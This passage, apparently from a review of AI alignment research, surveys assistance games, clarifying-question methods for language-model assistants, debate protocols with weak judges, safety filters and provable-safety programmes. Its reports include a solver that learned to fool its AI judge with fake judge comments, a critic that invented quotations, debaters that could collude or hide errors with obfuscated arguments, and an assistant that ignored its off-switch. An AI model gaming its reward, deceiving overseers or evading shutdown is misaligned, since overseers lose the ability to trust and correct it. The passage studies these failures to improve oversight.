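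Pure imitation instead produces a simulated player that is much slower than a real one, because its errors add up. A small mistake leads to a situation unlike any in the recordings, where the next prediction is worse. Adding search fixes this, but the researchers had to tune how strongly the search favours reward, since the model built faster than people when the weight on reward was high and more slowly when it was low.

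They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with models based on imitation and search did best overall. So the usual assumption that people behave near-optimally made assistants measurably worse, even in a task with a clear goal and no obvious reason for people to act strangely.

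### The test with real people

Sixteen people each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an expert human assistant, and once with an assistant trained by imitation. The order varied, and nobody told them which assistant they had. Laidlaw and colleagues note that none of the assistants had seen the houses before.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. It dug out a foundation after someone marked the outline, and it continued a roof while the human worked elsewhere. Once, it built the walls a block too high. When the human removed one of the extra blocks, it helped remove the others.

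The comparison with imitation is uneven because AssistanceZero had far more practice at assisting. It had about eight million steps of practice, while the imitation-trained assistant learned from 10,000 simulated games of a human building alone and then from just nine recorded games with an expert assistant. The researchers tried 540 training set-ups for the imitation-trained assistant, so its poor result isn't due to carelessness. Its training resembles the first stages of training a language model, but the study has no equivalent of full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge whether a single step left was better than a step up. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF.

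The study measured helpfulness and provides little evidence about safety. The worst this assistant could do was spoil a house. Nobody tried to switch it off mid-task, gave it an incomplete reward function, or tested it under pressure to cut corners. It was also less capable than a human expert, so the results don't show how a much more capable assistant would behave. The goal head could always represent the true blueprint, which rules out the kind of error that made Carey's assistant ignore its switch. Laidlaw and colleagues favour assistance games partly because such games should remove the incentive to deceive people, but the experiment didn't test for deception.

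### What a fast algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of coming close to the best possible policy. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a simpler game that the same human and assistant play repeatedly. In each round, the human has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both see the reward, unlike in the basic game, where the assistant doesn't see it. With the paper's polynomial-time algorithms, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

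A case in which the human's actions are only signals shows where this number comes from. Suppose the human has two buttons, and the assistant decides which playlist each one starts. Playlist A suits moods 1, 2 and 3, playlist B suits moods 4, 5 and 6, and playlist C suits moods 1, 2, 4 and 5. The best choice is A and B, which together cover all six moods. A simple method would pick the playlist that suits the most moods, then the one that adds the most new moods. It would pick C first, then A or B, and cover five.

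With k buttons, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the moods covered so far and the most that any choice could cover. After k picks, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is 25% for two buttons and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. The picks therefore always cover at least 63% of the maximum. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a playlist adds less if the others already cover many moods. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that replies in an assistance game have diminishing returns too, even when the human's actions also matter for their own sake. Their algorithm is more elaborate but reaches the same 63%.

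They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". RP is the class that a computer can solve quickly by making random choices, with a small chance of missing a "yes". Hardly anyone expects the two to be equal, because many problems that seem intractable would then have fast solutions. The proof relies on the difficulty of the playlist problem. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that it is NP-hard to tell whether some choice of k playlists covers every mood or whether every choice misses about 37% of them. A fast algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% in every assistance game could distinguish these two cases.

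An algorithm can still do much better than this limit in a particular game. The guarantee covers only the average, so an assistant could satisfy it by getting 63% of someone's moods right and the same 37% wrong every time. If a disaster counts as 0 and a normal day as 1, the guarantee allows a disaster on more than a third of days.

It also requires the human to follow an algorithm. In each round, the human must compute a good plan for both players and carry out the human half, changing plans rarely so that the assistant has time to learn the right replies. The assistant's part is simpler, since it needs to know only its own options, the human's action and the reward. People stick to habits, but they don't compute joint plans. Learning may also be slow, because halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree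 on a code beforehand.

Finally, the guarantee allows preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to what the players do. If preferences respond in the worst possible way, the loss per round never shrinks to zero. With three possible preferences and two signals, it can stay at or above one sixth of the maximum reward. Real people don't change their preferences to thwart an assistant, but the guarantee still doesn't cover Bob, whose recommender turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

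### Games that take one round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* by Lazarski and Fisac, also from July 2026, looks for games that are easy to solve exactly. In its example, a human and an assistant have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% belief in A and interprets the human as acting alone. Someone who wants A has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants B does so half the time. When the human places a block at the side, the assistant's belief in A rises only to a third, so it adds a block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top, the assistant adds one at the side, which also completes B, so a human who wants A can't get it with either move.

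A pragmatic assistant, which expects the human to choose informative actions, reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top to avoid confusion. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever its initial belief. A person who wants B loses nothing by starting on top to signal it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by using it. The calculation takes about as long as it would if the assistant already knew the goal.

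They call this assistant corrigible because people can always steer it to the goal they want. This is narrower than accepting a shutdown, and it depends on the human giving the right signal. Someone who wants B but carelessly starts at the side will get A from the pragmatic assistant, whereas the literal one would have given them B. The proof assumes a perfectly rational human, and the tests involved no people.

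The condition also limits the size of the game. If every goal needs its own signal, the human must have at least as many actions as there are goals. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, so no single action could identify which house the assistant should help build.

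## Can assistance games guide language-model assistants?

A chatbot user could want almost anything, so the range of possible goals is even larger than in the building game. But the user can describe the goal in words and answer questions about it, which the Minecraft players couldn't do. Since 2025, researchers have used these descriptions and answers to build assistance games around language models.

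### A conversation as a game

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) defines a *conversational assistance game*. One question in the paper is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which is ambiguous because the film has several versions.

| Part of the game | In a conversation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The messages so far, plus anything the assistant can change, such as files | The question about Santa |
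| Human's actions | Requests, answers and corrections | "I meant the remake" |
| Assistant's actions | Questions, answers and actions in the world | "Which version do you mean?" |
| Hidden goal θ | An intent written in words | "Who played Santa in the 1994 remake?" |
| Reward | How well the result fits the intent, minus the burden on the human | The right name, minus the time spent reading and typing |

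The human model is a language model, prompted to reply as someone with a given intent would. A language model also scores how well an answer serves each intent. Because the human model is fixed, the game becomes a POMDP, as in the work of Fern and colleagues.

In RLHF, raters usually compare single answers. This puts a clarifying question at a disadvantage, because it pays off only in a later answer that the rater doesn't see. In the game, a question is worth whatever it adds to the final result. (Developers could also ask raters to score whole conversations, which would remove much of the difference.)

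The definition still gives the human one fixed intent. In a real conversation, someone might ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for 12, then remember that a guest can't eat dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Its program prompts a language model to propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. The paper makes "no claims of optimality or convergence" for this program.

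Their reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. This raises the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories again, because an assistant that fully maximised this number would have a reason to talk people into goals that are easy to satisfy. Their program doesn't plan that far ahead, but a stronger one might.

### When to ask and when to act

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' own method is called REVOIR. It needs no training, only a series of prompts to an existing language model. When answering questions, it works like this:

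1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes five possible intents.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation. The program rescales the ratings so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
3. To estimate the value of acting, it drafts an answer and scores it against each intent. The value is the weighted average of the scores, minus the burden of reading the answer. If the human can send a correction, the program adds the expected value of a second try.
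4. To estimate the value of asking, it drafts five questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a human with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. It then subtracts the burden of the question and the reply.
5. It does whichever has the higher value. If the conversation continues, it starts again from the first step.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the human means the 1947 film, with Edmund Gwenn, and a 30% chance that they mean the 1994 remake, with Richard Attenborough. The right name is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so answering "Edmund Gwenn" has an expected value of 0.7. If asking which film they mean and waiting for the reply subtracts 0.1, asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant asks. If it subtracts 0.4, asking is worth only 0.6, so the assistant answers straight away.

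Now suppose the human can correct a wrong answer, also at a cost of 0.1. Answering first is worth

0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.97,

which is better than asking. This is sensible for a film question, since most people would rather say "no, the remake" occasionally than answer a question every time. It would be a bad policy for buying a non-refundable ticket. If a wrong purchase costs a further 1, acting first is worth only 0.67, and the assistant should ask.

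The game's definition allows for penalties like this, but the experiments hardly test them. The question-answering experiment penalized only long messages, and the household experiment applied a tiny flat penalty per question. Neither shows how REVOIR behaves when a mistake is serious or permanent.

### What REVOIR achieved

The household experiment used simulated people with hidden preferences about breakfast, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the finished meal satisfied:

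| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 2.3 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

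With example profiles in its prompt, REVOIR scored much higher than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions. Its 58.8% score came from an easier test, in which the examples included the profile of the person it was serving. For people whose profiles weren't among the examples, it scored 56%, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned model.

The rows without examples suggest that the ask-or-act rule doesn't explain most of this gain. REVOIR did no better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning when it tracked a few complete profiles of what a person might like, but its score rose by more than 16 points when it gave each preference its own probability. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly had AssistanceZero predict each block of the house separately. An assistance game needs some way to represent beliefs, but researchers can't tell from the theory which one will work.

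The household version of REVOIR asks all its questions before cooking, so it can't start on the crust and ask about the filling later, as Shah's pie-baking robot could. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useless on its own but leads to a useful one.

On ambiguous questions like the one about Santa, REVOIR gave better answers than ordinary reasoning agents using the same models. Methods that ask questions until they are fairly certain gave answers that were nearly as good, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In tests with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the simulated user could correct it.

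When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the ordinary agents' reasoning effort, the agents asked fewer questions. Above the "low" setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to write a better answer to whatever they had assumed the question meant. This is a little worrying, because one might hope that more time to think would help a model notice that it was guessing. But the experiment used small or older models, and the strongest current ones may behave differently.

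An assistant can respond to an ambiguous question by covering several interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason and answer directly, listed the actors from several versions of the film. Answers like this beat every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length.

The users in both experiments were language models. Nine people checked some of the question-answering conversations and agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But when the simulated user rejected an answer, people agreed in only 8 of 18 cases. Real people might be satisfied sooner, which could make the benefit of clarifying smaller than the experiment suggests.

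### Similar behaviour without the game

Several groups have arrived at much the same behaviour without assistance games. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) start from decision theory and a theory of conversation in which speakers weigh what a message achieves against the effort of communicating it. Their rule, almost the same as REVOIR's, is to ask the question with the highest expected benefit, as long as that benefit outweighs the burden of asking. They made a correct medical diagnosis worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same doubt could justify more questions about a patient. Across four kinds of task, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

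This overlap is unsurprising because fixing the human model reduces the game to a problem that decision theorists have studied since at least the 1960s.

Other researchers train the behaviour into the model. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tell the assistant how much each question and each word of its answer will cost. The assistant then talks to a simulated user who knows which meaning is correct, and the reward is

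accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer.

One approach repeatedly retrains the assistant on its most successful conversations with a simulated user. This is very close to an assistance game, since only the simulated user knows the goal and both sides work towards the same result. It differs in that only the assistant learns.

The training taught the assistant to ask questions less often as the penalty for asking rose. It asked a question in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty, 43% when each question lost it 2 points out of 100, and 18% when each lost it 20. Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite, asking in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and 50% when the penalty was 20 points. So giving a model the right objective in a prompt doesn't ensure that the model will act on it.

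In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed some details, and trained a small model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The model's reward was the share of missing details recovered in its final description. Training raised this share from 28% to 78% in the main test. When the model couldn't ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the model had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better.

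The researchers then showed pictures to 76 people, who tried to recreate them with an image generator. The assistant kept asking questions until the person chose to stop. People using the trained assistant got closer matches and answered fewer questions, an average of 2.8 compared with 4.9 for the untrained one. They also finished faster, although the questions and answers were longer.

The simulated users' patience did not depend on how good the questions were. Real people seem to have stopped once they thought they had said enough, which happened sooner with the better assistant. The training therefore helped even though its model of the human was wrong about patience. However, the task was favourable because participants could look at the picture throughout, so they knew exactly what they wanted, as the human does in the basic assistance game. Participants also decided when to stop, so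 the study tested which questions the assistant asked but not whether it knew when to ask.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead reward questions whose replies make the model assign a higher probability to a written description of the user's true goal. Across five agents doing customer-service tasks, this improved the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps.

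The question that removes the most uncertainty is not always the most helpful one to ask. Suppose an assistant is booking a flight. It thinks the traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat would reduce the value of the trip by 0.05. It is 90% sure of the date, and the wrong date would make the trip worthless, a loss of 1. Asking about the seat removes more uncertainty (1 bit, against 0.47 for the date), but asking about the date prevents a larger expected loss (0.1, against 0.025 for the seat). An assistant that chooses questions by their value of information would therefore ask about the date first.

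A clarifying question helps only if the assistant can use the reply. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026), two small models learned to ask for clarification on about 70% of ambiguous financial questions, up from almost never. But when they asked, they answered correctly only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey mainly blame the models' handling of the reply, but their measure also includes cases where the model asked about the wrong thing, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed. An exact solver would not mishandle the reply, because Bayesian updating uses all the information in it.

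### Games between models

Another line of research, easily confused with assistance games, uses game theory to train language models. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. In its most common form, the players are two policies for the same language model. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a rater would prefer its answer to the other's.

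This helps when no reward function fits people's judgements. Suppose most raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can happen when different raters care about different things. No reward function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A, but the game still has a solution. If the majorities are all the same size, the solution is a policy that gives each answer a third of the time, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

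The game here is a training method. Neither player is a human with a hidden goal, and the assistant has no reason to ask anyone a question, so the results about teaching, asking and switching off don't apply. Some of the work that Cai and colleagues cover does treat the raters as players who might misreport their preferences to influence the model, which is closer to the example of the flatmates and their thermostat.

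### What survives the translation

Assistance games are a useful guide to designing conversations in which the assistant keeps several interpretations open, takes the human's time into account, and judges a question by how much it improves the result. REVOIR shows that a program built this way can work, but the methods that don't use the game suggest that designers can get most of this guidance from ordinary decision theory.

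The main loss is the human's role as a second player. In the original game, the human can teach through their actions, but REVOIR's simulated human only answers questions and makes corrections. People probably do adapt to a chatbot, for instance by spelling out things it got wrong last time, and a full game could represent this.

REVOIR eases one limitation of ordinary Bayesian assistants, which can never learn a goal that they initially gave a probability of zero. It can add new intents to its list after every message, so a human who says "actually, I meant the stage musical" can introduce a possibility that wasn't there. This works only if the human notices the misunderstanding and says so.

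The guarantees are harder to keep with a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that asking a question never makes the expected result worse, leaving aside the burden of asking. This is the same theorem about free information that underlies the off-switch game. It requires the assistant to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so its average belief after a reply, weighted by the probability of each reply, must equal its belief before. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the human means the 1947 film, so it expects the reply "the old one" with a probability of 70%. If that reply would raise its belief to 95% and "the remake" would lower it to 40%, the average would be 78.5% rather than the required 70%. A language model can produce such inconsistent numbers when it rates each conversation separately.

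Exact solutions would avoid this, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* finds them only for a special class of games, and no existing solver handles open-ended language. The models trained by Berant and colleagues and by Pranav and colleagues are even further from the theory, since they learn when or what to ask without having to calculate beliefs.

Their training does avoid one problem with RLHF. Because the designers wrote down the true goal beforehand, they could reward the model for getting it right instead of for pleasing the user. This leaves less room for the flattery and false reports that Williams and colleagues found when they trained on simulated ratings. The training still depends on how the simulated user behaves. Deng and colleagues had to make theirs strict, because the model doesn't learn to ask good questions if the user reveals the goal in response to any vague one. This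 kind of training also works only for tasks whose goal someone can write down in advance.

Asking a question is also a much weaker form of deference than accepting a shutdown. In the film example with a penalty of 0.1 for asking and no corrections, REVOIR stops asking once it is more than 90% sure, whether or not it is right. If the language model is overconfident, it will ask too rarely, just as an overconfident assistant in the off-switch game bypasses the human. None of these studies included an instruction to stop halfway through a task that the assistant calculated was worth finishing.

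## Does a proof about the model hold for the system that is built?

A theorem holds for a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. For example, the proof that asking a clarifying question never hurts on average assumes Bayesian updating, which language models only approximate. Researchers have also tried to prove much more ambitious claims: that people can judge the work of far more capable AI systems, that an assistant will never cause certain kinds of harm, and that some agreements between people and AI would take too long to reach.

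### How a debate can help a weak judge

RLHF fails when raters can't tell good answers from bad ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue about an answer and rewarding the one that convinces a human judge. The human does less in a debate than in an assistance game. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models the human as an active player, describes the human in a debate as a passive judge.

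*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step to defend it. The opponent objects to one step, which calls a library, and the first AI points to the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge can check this last claim quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

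Each exchange narrows the dispute. Suppose an AI claims to have done a million-step calculation correctly. It states its result at the halfway point, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, and the two repeat this on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Irving and his co-authors proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, however long a computer would need to answer it alone. For example, working out who wins from a given position in a board game may take longer than anyone has, but if two perfect players disagree about it, they can play the game, and the judge only has to see who wins.

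Real debaters aren't perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose an AI claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no publicly known fast way to find them. The dishonest AI divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The honest AI knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. Even with only six rounds of ten claims each, guessing would find the false claim in about one debate in a million. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after such arguments came up naturally in experiments.

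One solution, from a 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen and others, is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, so the judge would lose the benefit of checking only one small part.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. One AI, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and marks its estimate as too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The two repeat this process on the chosen claim until they reach the last one, which a human judges.

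In the prime number example, the estimator can assign a 100% chance that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and a 10% chance to each range. (The prover needs to rule out only the smaller factor.) The estimator then gives the number no chance of being prime, yet gives each claim that a range has no factor a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it probably picks an empty range, where the 90% estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to 1 point. The prover gets very little reward because it can't find an estimate that is badly wrong.

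Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answer to every claim it makes and its argument is *stable*. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward low. This estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover if each round has few claims.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole:

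P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and a higher ρ means a more fragile argument. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is only that most studies find this, ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A 1% doubt about each study then leaves at most a 4% doubt about the claim.

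The drawback is that an honest prover may lose with a correct but fragile argument, because the estimator can defeat it by slightly lowering the probability it assigns to each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish correct fragile arguments from incorrect ones. Training also gets slower as arguments get more fragile. With six rounds, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ⁶ debates, which is about 4,000 if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 10. The bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

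Another limit is that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and ordinary training still has to find it. The proof builds this estimator by repeatedly comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the procedure "cannot be run".

### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) provides the best evidence about human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3%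 to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the two groups didn't start at the same level. Combining several human judges in a weighted vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, though this could be due to chance.

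Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, debate improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two it had no effect. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

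Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, because a single critique provided almost all the benefit. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which a weak judge can settle hard questions only because many rounds narrow the dispute.

The theorems concern AI systems that learn to debate, but those experiments used models that had already been trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to debate. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human raters. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family learned to solve competition-style maths problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions. For example, if six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

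| How the solver learned | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic's gain at the peak is small, but its effect afterwards matters more. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by adding comments written as if by the judge. These comments eventually appeared in almost all its solutions, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers don't have the true answers for most real tasks, so they couldn't tell when to stop training.

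The critic also learned bad habits. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and wrote in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for the judge's weakness, which is some evidence that extra rounds can help after all. They also tried instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

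Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are not very worried about a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence attorney and note that developers will discard it after training and keep only the solver. They are more worried that a word limit may cut off a valid criticism. They also point out that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AI systems try as hard as they can to win. Two systems that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so debate training has to start before the systems become misaligned.

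*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate itself on questions about long reading passages, and it didn't work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover hardly changed during training, and in a sample debate the smaller claims had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn. That conclusion is premature, because their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and their debates were shallow. They also worked from a version of the theory that Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.

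None of these experiments meets the theorem's assumptions:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim | In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge ruled on a whole solution after one critique |
| The judge is right about that claim | AI judges fell for long critiques and invented quotations |
| Training finds the best strategies | Guan and Hou's prover learned almost nothing, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to nitpick |
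| The argument is stable | In a maths solution, one wrong step can change the answer |

The training experiment is therefore good evidence for a method inspired by debate theory, but it provides little evidence about whether the theorem applies. Its success suggests that a critic can be useful even when the theorem's assumptions fail. But the theorem was meant to show that a judge could oversee systems far more capable than itself, and the experiment didn't test that because its maths judge was only slightly weaker than the solver.

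### Blocking an action before it is too late

Control engineers usually try to keep systems such as aircraft and power grids out of a few disastrous states. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) want to do the same for assistants that talk to people.

An action can be harmless in itself and still make harm unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, needs 75 metres to stop, and makes one decision per second. A traffic jam is 100 metres ahead. If the car keeps going for another second, it will be 70 metres from the jam and unable to stop in time, so it has to brake now. If the jam were 110 metres away, the car could wait another second.

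In Bajcsy and Fisac's version for a chatbot, a child who is home alone asks how to make popcorn. Telling the child to take a bowl does no harm by itself. But the child might take a metal bowl and start the microwave before sending another message, so the assistant should say "a microwave-safe bowl" from the start.

They model the conversation as a game. A situation is safe if the assistant has some policy that avoids disaster whatever the human does, within a set of actions the assistant considers possible. Their safety filter has three parts:

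- a fallback policy, which tries only to avoid disaster
- a monitor, which checks before each action whether the fallback would still work afterwards
- a rule that lets the action through if it passes the check and otherwise replaces it

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the fallback works at the start and the human stays within the set, the filtered assistant never reaches a situation that it classifies as a disaster. The guarantee holds for any ordinary policy, so the assistant behind the filter can be a language model that nobody fully understands.

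The human model is a set of possible actions, with no probabilities and no reward function. The assistant doesn't have to know what the child wants or how rational the child is, which avoids most of the errors in human models that cause failures in assistance games. But the designers have to choose how large to make the set. If it includes every possible action, hardly any advice about a kitchen is safe, and the assistant becomes useless. If it leaves out using a metal bowl, the filter lets the dangerous advice through.

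The words "that it regards as" also matter, because if a chatbot doesn't notice that its remark deeply hurt someone, the conversation still counts as safe under the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac define safety this way because an assistant can't directly observe a person's state of mind.

The proof also holds only if the monitor predicts correctly. Engineers can base a car's monitor on physics, but the monitor for a conversation would be a trained neural network, and Bajcsy and Fisac expect this to limit engineers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. For an assistant with 100 million users a week, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per user would still mean 100 disasters a week. When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote their paper, engineers had built such filters only for physical systems, and the evidence for chatbots was a few examples in which GPT-4 recognised household dangers.

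### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also from 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a broader programme called "guaranteed safe AI". A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

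For an insulin pump, the world model describes how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise, and the specification gives a safe range. The verifier has to prove that the pump's software keeps blood sugar in that range for every patient and day the world model covers. If a patient takes up marathon running and the model doesn't cover this, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to that patient.

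One objection is that people and societies are much harder to specify than blood sugar. An assistant that advises millions of people affects their friendships, jobs and how they vote. Nobody has equations for these effects, and people disagree about which are acceptable. A proof based on a poor model of society could even do harm by making people less careful.

Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to include everything people care about. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish *values*, which an assistant should serve as well as it can, from *needs*, which it must never violate. People need to avoid poisoning and financial ruin, for example, and they agree about such needs far more than about what makes a good life. Society can set some needs as rules for every assistant. Others follow from common sense, which a language model may already have learned, or from personal facts, such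 as an allergy, that a user mentions or the assistant infers. The world model can also be made more conservative by allowing for many possible reactions instead of predicting one.

This reply is convincing when the harm has to pass through something engineers can measure, such as a dose, a speed or a bank transfer. A rule that an assistant may not transfer more than £500 without the user's confirmation needs no theory of human nature. The reply is much less convincing for persuasion, because a user whom the assistant has talked into a bad investment will confirm the transfer. Bajcsy and Fisac include psychological harm and social exclusion among their examples of disasters, and no instrument measures either reliably.

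### How long would it take to agree?

If designers can't write down what people want, perhaps the human and the assistant could reach agreement by talking. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long this would take. Nayebi starts from a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. He drops the assumption of a shared prior and lets the reasoners exchange messages until they nearly agree about every task on a list.

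Nayebi proves a lower bound on the number of messages the players must exchange in the worst case, whatever method they use. The bound grows with the number of tasks and players, even if all the players have unlimited computing power. If each task took ten messages, a thousand unrelated tasks would take ten thousand. He concludes that a faster connection, such as a brain implant, wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because there could be too much information to exchange.

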